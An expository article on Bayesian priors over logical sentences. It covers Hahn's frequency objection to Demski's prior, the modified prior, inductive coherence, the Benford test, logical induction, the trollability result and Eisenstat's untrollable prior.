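Evidence often supports a proportion rather than a law without exceptions. Hahn says that under a good prior, learning that 90% of a series of sentences are true should make the probability of each about 0.9, unless logic requires a different value. Paul Christiano first pointed out that Demski's prior does not seem to have this property.

Let φ(1), φ(2), …, φ(10^100) be sentences that have no logical connection to one another or to the axioms. Hahn assumes that the process is as likely to draw each sentence as its negation, so each starts with probability 1/2. Let X be the statement that exactly 90% of these sentences are true.

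Hahn reasons that, given X, the process still settles the first 2 × 10^99 or so sentences by flipping a fair coin. About half of these are false. That uses up the 10^99 false sentences that X allows, so the other 8 × 10^99 must all be true. If the process settled the sentences in a random order, each sentence would have a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, as it should.

But the process tends to draw short sentences first. φ(7) will almost always be among the coin flips, so its probability stays at about 0.5. The same happens to sentences about some very large numbers. Hahn's example is to multiply 7^(7^(7^7)) by π, round down and keep the last 100 digits. The result looks like any other number of that size, but it has a short description, so the prior also gives the corresponding sentence a probability of about 0.5. That makes the sentence five times as likely to be an exception as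 the 90% figure suggests.

### Does symmetry give the right answer?

A commenter on the workshop results objected that Hahn had in effect added X as an axiom instead of conditioning on it, which would mean discarding the runs in which X is false. If the process draws only the φ sentences and their negations, every combination of truth values is equally likely, whatever order the sentences are drawn in. The combinations in which 90% of the φ sentences are true remain equally likely after conditioning, so by symmetry each sentence has a probability of exactly 0.9.

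The commenter gave a smaller example with three sentences, a, b and c, of which exactly one is true. Three of the eight equally likely combinations of truth values meet this condition, and each sentence is true in one of them, so each has a probability of 1/3. Hahn's method would start with a fair coin flip for a and give it a probability of 1/2.

Hahn acknowledged that the hurried write-up might contain a mistake, but replied that the symmetry disappears if the process can also draw the statement being conditioned on. Let q be "exactly one of a, b and c is true", and suppose the process assigns a truth value to a first, then to q, then to b and c. Both q and its negation are possible whether a is true or false, so q is true half the time in either case. Given q, a therefore still has a probability of 1/2, while b and c have 1/4 each. The commenter found this clarifying.

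We can tell which analysis fits the original example by comparing the ways X could come true. Of the 2^N possible results of N coin flips, about 2^(0.47N) have exactly 90% heads, so the chance of getting exactly 90% heads is about 2^(−0.53N). For N = 10^100, that is 2^(−0.53×10^100). X could also come true because the process draws X itself, which is a single sentence. Even if X took a thousand symbols to write and each symbol cut its probability by a factor of 100, the process would draw X first with probability 10^−2,000, or about 2^−6,600.

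Therefore, in nearly all the runs that survive conditioning, the process drew X, or another short sentence that implies X or makes it much more likely, before the coin flips had ruled it out. The symmetry argument applies only to the few runs that survived through lucky coin flips, so it does not justify the 0.9.

This does not establish Hahn's 0.5 either. That figure is right for runs in which the process drew X and no other sentence linking the φ's. Demski objected in the same discussion that simple laws can also make X true. One such law is "φ(n) is true exactly when n is not a multiple of 10", which makes φ(7) true. It is probably much shorter than X, since X has to express counting in first-order logic. Another is "φ(n) is true exactly when n is greater than 10^99", which makes φ(7) false. So the probability of φ(7) depends on which laws the language can express briefly, and nothing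 in the construction brings it closer to 0.9.

Simple laws don't help if the exceptions follow no pattern. Someone asked in another comment about a long series of sentences that each have a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. Would the prior learn to give new ones a probability of 0.9, or would it keep the briefly described ones closer to 0.5? One suggestion was that the prior could learn a theory in which φ(n) means "F(n) or H(n)", with F and H left otherwise unspecified. If F(n) and H(n) behave like independent coin flips, φ(n) is true about 75% of the time, and more elaborate definitions could come closer to 90%.

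The actual process gives a lower figure, because it can also draw φ(n) or its negation directly. If F(n), H(n), φ(n) and their negations were the only sentences it could draw, all with equal chances, φ(n) would have a probability of 2/3. With k components instead of two, the same calculation gives k/(k + 1), so nine components give 0.9 for every n, however long its description. After 1,000 observations, 90% of them true, conditioning would favor this theory over plain coin flips by a factor of about 2^530. That is some reason to think the prior can learn frequencies, but the real grammar has many other sentences that would change the numbers. *a problem with the modified demski prior*, which uses a biased coin to argue against a later variant, suggests that a similar argument would apply to the original.

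The workshop also considered several repairs. Another commenter proposed drawing every sentence with equal probability. This would remove the bias towards short sentences, but it would also remove the preference for simple theories and would work only for a finite set of sentences. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent probabilities that maximize a function similar to entropy. Another idea was to use compression. A series in which 90% of the sentences are true contains only about 0.47 bits of information per sentence, so a smaller number of other sentences could determine the whole series, and drawing those might produce the right frequencies automatically.

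Hahn thought the most promising approach was to change the evidence. The reasoner would condition on "a φ chosen at random, with shorter ones more likely, is true with probability 90%" instead of "90% of the φ's are true". Short sentences would then make up most of the average, so the process could not decide all of them by fair coin flips. But the language cannot refer to the weights that the process uses, so it would need new symbols for them and new coherence rules for those symbols.

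## How was the prior changed, and why did logical induction take another route?

The estimates of P_L converge to coherent probabilities, but convergence puts no limit on how bad any single estimate can be. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an algorithm could give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it finds a proof, switch to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. If the theorem states what a long computation will output, running the computation would prove it, so the algorithm might give no useful estimate until the output is already known. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore set conditions on the estimates themselves and used a variant of the prior that meets those conditions.

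### Drawing programs instead of sentences

The modified Demski prior draws programs by feeding random bits to a universal computer, which prints a finite or infinite list of sentences for each draw. The process keeps the whole list if it is consistent with the base theory and every list kept so far, and otherwise discards the whole list. As before, the probability of a sentence S is the chance that S ends up in the theory. If a k-bit program prints only S, it has a 2^−k chance of being drawn first, so S has at least that probability unless the base theory refutes it.

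Lists matter because some theories need infinitely many axioms. Peano arithmetic has a separate induction axiom for each property that its language can define, and a process that draws axioms one at a time could at any point draw the negation of an induction axiom it has not yet drawn. But a short program can print all the axioms. If that program takes 500 bits, a process that draws lists has a positive probability, 2^−500, of adopting all of Peano arithmetic on its first draw.

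*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* calls this the key advance over the original prior. The two priors differ less here when the language has spare predicates, as it does in Demski's 2012 paper. William Craig and Robert Vaught proved in 1958 that a single sentence with extra predicates can replace any computable list of axioms whose models are all infinite. The original process can draw that sentence instead of the whole list.

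### Recognising patterns before the proofs arrive

Let M_n(S) be the nth estimate of the probability of S. A sequence of sentences φ1, φ2, φ3, … is quickly computable if a program can print them in order and reach φn in a time polynomial in n, such as n³ steps. Only writing the sentences down has to be quick, and their proofs can be astronomically long. Inductive coherence has three conditions:

1. The estimate M_n of a contradiction approaches 0.
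2. If a sequence is quickly computable and each φn provably implies the next, M_n(φn) converges.
3. If three sequences are quickly computable and exactly one of φn, ψn and χn is provably true for each n, then M_n(φn) + M_n(ψn) + M_n(χn) approaches 1.

The third condition has the strongest consequences. Suppose every φn is a theorem, and let ψn and χn always be "0 = 1". The probabilities of ψn and χn go to 0, so M_n(φn) must approach 1. For large n, the nth estimate therefore assigns the nth theorem a probability close to 1, even if its proof is found much later. A single sentence repeated forever also counts as a quickly computable sequence, so the three conditions together imply ordinary coherence in the limit.

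*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* contains the original proof, due mainly to Benja Fallenstein, that the modified prior has an approximation with these properties. In the version that Garrabrant and colleagues published, the nth estimate comes from drawing 2^n programs, running each for 2^n steps, and searching proofs of length up to 2^n for contradictions.

To see why theorems approach probability 1, suppose a 20-bit program prints φ1, φ2 and so on, all of them theorems. The chance that the draws miss this program is about 37% at n = 20 but only about 10^−14 at n = 25. For large n, the program also has enough time to print φn. Since it prints only theorems, the process can reject the program's list only after keeping some earlier list that contradicts the base theory. Only finitely many draws come before the program, and each contradiction among them has a finite proof, so a long enough search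 finds them all. From then on, the process keeps the program's list, including φn, without needing a proof of φn.

The conditions concern n, the index of the estimate M_n, not the time needed to compute it. M_n averages over every possible choice of 2^n strings of 2^n bits, which is already 2^1,024 combinations at n = 5.

### The biased coin

Garrabrant and colleagues had no reason to expect that inductive coherence would assign a probability of 1/10 to "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7". Demski argued that the modified prior fails to learn frequencies even for an ordinary coin.

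Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and S(n) means that flip n is heads. After N − 1 flips, Demski predicts flip N from the programs that agree with every flip so far, weighting each by its chance of coming up in a draw. Programs that have predicted every flip lose a constant fraction of their combined weight each time. A thousand flips of this coin contain about 880 bits of information, so by then these programs have a weight of about 2^−880. Other programs print nothing about the first 999 flips and begin at flip 1,000. They need only about 20 bits to specify the number 1,000, so their weight is closer to 2^−20. These programs dominate the prediction, even though no flip has tested them and so nothing has moved their predictions towards 30%.

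Demski called this a proof sketch with a gap at the end. Some programs predict only some of the flips, and Demski could not rule out that these programs keep the prior from failing. This seemed unlikely, because the flips can eliminate bad programs only after those programs make predictions.

The sketch has a more serious problem if "learning" means Bayesian conditioning. After drawing a program that ignores the first 999 flips, the process still has to assign outcomes to those flips, and conditioning discards every run that gets one wrong. Ignoring those flips therefore doesn't protect a program from losing probability over them.

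The modified prior learns the coin's bias by conditioning on the flips. Some program of k bits uses the rest of its random input to simulate a 30% coin, so the prior gives every sequence of flips at least 2^−k times its true probability. The standard convergence proof for Solomonoff's prior then applies. It shows that the expected squared errors of the predictions sum to less than 0.35k over infinitely many flips, so the predictions approach 30%.

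Demski's calculation fits a reasoner who adds each observed flip to the base theory, because every run then starts with the past flips already included. The same difference gave 21/32 and 20/32 in the six-sentence example, but here it may determine whether the prior learns at all. The approximation also handles proofs by adding to the base theory, so the sketch still counts against the prior for questions like the digits of π.

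### The Benford test

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues treated frequencies as a separate problem in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (2016). Their test uses numbers far too large to calculate. In arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many 3s. These numbers are all powers of 3, and about 30.1% (log10 2) of the powers of 3 begin with a 1, an instance of Benford's law. An algorithm passes if, within a set running time, its probability for "the first digit is 1" approaches 30.1% as the number of arrows grows.

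A program could pass the original test by having the answer 30.1% built in, so the generalized test covers every quickly recognisable set of provable or refutable sentences that looks random. In such a set, a fraction p of the sentences are true, and no quick program can select a subset whose fraction of true sentences stays noticeably different from p. The allowed deviation over the first m selected sentences shrinks roughly as 1/√m and is larger when the selecting program is longer.

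To estimate a sentence's probability, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues looks for a simple class that contains the sentence, counts how many earlier members are true, and searches for a subclass in which the frequency of true sentences is different. It passes the generalized test. It would also pass the original test if the first digits of these numbers have no exploitable pattern, which seems likely but remains a conjecture. However, the algorithm is not designed to produce coherent probabilities, even in the limit.

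MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* announced inductive coherence alongside a more developed version of the frequency work. The methods for each problem did not appear to help with the other, and a single algorithm for both looked hard to find.

### Pricing sentences

Logical induction solved both problems later in 2016. Garrabrant and colleagues dropped the random theory and treated the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day, a deductive process publishes more theorems and the algorithm sets new prices. A trader is a program that responds to the prices with orders to buy and sell, and runs in time polynomial in the number of days. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses.

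Shares can have a guaranteed combined value even when no proof will ever settle the sentences they are on. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither sentence alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least $10 under every assignment of truth values still possible. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat the purchase forever, so the two prices must eventually total at least about $1.

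The difficulty is finding one set of prices that no trader can exploit. A commenter on Yuan's article explains that the algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one, giving each a weight, and looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader who buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 or above would profit at any price. The criterion therefore requires orders to vary continuously with prices, and a fixed-point theorem then guarantees that suitable prices exist.

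### How logical induction compares with the Demski prior

Both methods produce coherent probabilities in the limit. Logical induction also implies inductive coherence and guarantees much more. For example, suppose a quickly computable series of groups of seven sentences has exactly three true sentences in each group. Logical induction's prices for the sentences in each group come to add up to about $3 before anyone knows which three are true.

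Both P_L and logical induction keep some weight on simple sentences. P_L has the lower bound G(S). In logical induction, the limiting price of an unrefuted sentence is at least C × 2^−k, where k is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a fixed constant. The price cannot approach zero, because a trader with $1 could then buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on, and end up with unlimited shares. The guarantee covers only the limit, so an algorithm could set every price to zero on day 23 and still satisfy the criterion. The limiting prices also dominate Solomonoff's prior multiplicatively, whereas Demski only conjectured an exponential relation for P_L.

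Logical induction has a clear advantage in learning frequencies. If no efficient method can predict certain remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, because otherwise a trader could profit by betting on one digit after another. No comparable theorem shows that the Demski prior's estimates learn the mathematical frequencies they should.

The Sawin–Demski theorem shows that neither method can satisfy the Gaifman condition. With Peano arithmetic as the base theory, a logical inductor assigns high probability by day n to the claim that no contradiction has a proof shorter than f(n) symbols, for any computable function f. But the probability it assigns to "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays below 1 in the limit.

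Both are also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and their guarantees give little indication of how long a trader's opportunity might last.

### Misleading a mathematician with true statements

Logical induction does not require the price changes that follow a proof to be Bayesian updates. Another line of work kept Bayes' theorem and looked for a computable prior that could treat each proof as evidence. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* describes a general obstacle. Take a computable prior that obeys propositional logic and gives no theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 0. By choosing which theorems to reveal, someone can drive its probability for any uncertain sentence φ up and down at will. The post calls this "trolling", and its proof is due mainly to Garrabrant:

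1. Given φ, some theorem τ must have a probability of about 1/2 or less. Otherwise a program could use these probabilities to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible.
2. Since τ is a theorem, so is "φ implies τ". The troll reveals this.
3. As in the earlier example of conditioning on proofs, this rules out the cases where φ is true and τ is false, so the odds of φ roughly halve.

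Ten such theorems lower the probability of φ from 1/2 to about 1 in 1,000. The troll can then raise it again by using ¬φ in place of φ, and can alternate forever without saying anything false. Something similar happens to people. The axiom of choice implies that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled as two balls of the same size (the Banach–Tarski paradox), and learning this may make someone doubt the axiom.

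Mathematicians might mislead themselves even without a troll, by looking for proofs in an unlucky order. The post mentions one possible explanation, which is that the updates ignore how the information was selected. For example, someone estimating the colors in a ball pit should draw different conclusions from balls picked at random than from balls someone else chose to show them.

### Eisenstat's prior

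Sam Eisenstat's solution (*An Untrollable Mathematician*, 2018) adds to Demski's original process an assumption about how proved sentences are selected. The nth sentence drawn now stands for the nth sentence that someone proves. When S is the nth sentence proved, the reasoner conditions on "the nth sentence is S", which is more specific than "S is true". Eisenstat also checks for contradictions only in propositional logic, which treats a sentence such as "every number is even" as a single unit, so a truth table is always enough to complete the check.

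In the six-sentence example, conditioning on A→B appearing somewhere on the list gave B a probability of 21/32. Conditioning on A→B being drawn first gives 5/8, the same as adding A→B as an axiom. Conditioning on the first n sentences now matches adding them as axioms, because in both cases the process continues from those sentences.

This also limits what a troll can do. If the proofs so far settle neither S nor ¬S, the next draw has probability at least G(S) of being S and at least G(¬S) of being ¬S. The probability of S therefore stays between G(S) and 1 − G(¬S). If G(S) and G(¬S) are both 0.001, no selection of true statements can push the probability below 0.1% or above 99.9% until the proofs settle the question.

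The probabilities also converge, though those bounds alone would still allow wide swings. For any sentence S, there is a finite set of sentences so large that the process will almost certainly draw S or ¬S, if both remain possible, before anything outside the set. The probability of S then depends almost entirely on which combinations of truth values remain possible within the set. There are finitely many combinations, and proofs can only remove them, so the remaining combinations eventually stop changing. The limit depends on which sentences get proofs, not on the order of the proofs. It is fully coherent if every logical truth eventually gets a proof.

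A program can calculate Eisenstat's prior to any accuracy. With weights of 0.001 again, about 3,450 draws are enough to settle S with probability 99.9%, and each draw needs only a propositional check. The prior's computability does not conflict with the impossibility result for P_L, because the prior does not initially assign probability 1 to theorems that depend on reasoning about "every" and "some".

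Recent work supports giving up that knowledge at the start. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* proves that, as with P_L, no program can approach a probability assignment from below or from above if the assignment is coherent with Peano arithmetic. The paper still constructs approximable ones by taking the sentences in a fixed order and adding each unless its negation already follows. This is much like Demski's process without the randomness, though the paper does not cite Demski. Its authors judge approximability too weak to be useful and suggest requiring only that a reasoner who has learned A and "A implies B" be certain of B. Eisenstat's prior already meets this requirement, because ¬B would fail the propositional check.

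### Learning the rules of logic

Unlike the modified prior, Eisenstat's prior cannot rely on a program that prints an endless list of theorems. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* explains the problem with restoring this ability directly. A program might print S after any length of time, so no deadline could guarantee an accurate estimate. The post proposes drawing programs that check sentences instead of printing them. Each program reads the list so far and a proposed next sentence, then has a fixed time to accept or reject that sentence.

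The process keeps a pool of checking programs that have accepted everything on the list. When it draws S, it compares the total weight of the programs that accept only S with the weight of those that accept only ¬S. These weights set the odds of adding S or ¬S. One of the two is always added, which preserves the deadline. The process then removes the programs that accept only the other sentence, along with any that reject both or run out of time. As true theorems arrive, programs that enforce correct rules stay in the pool while competing programs are removed, so the prior's probabilities should come to follow those rules.

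Propositional consistency is one such rule and is no longer compulsory, so the prior allows uncertainty about Boolean formulas too large for anyone to evaluate, which Eisenstat's version does not. However, the post gives only informal arguments for these properties, and its author later found a difficulty. A sound rule with limited computing time can fail to detect that a set of sentences is inconsistent, accept it, and then have to reject both S and ¬S. The process would remove the rule at that point, so under the prior even correct rules of logic are expected to stop applying eventually.
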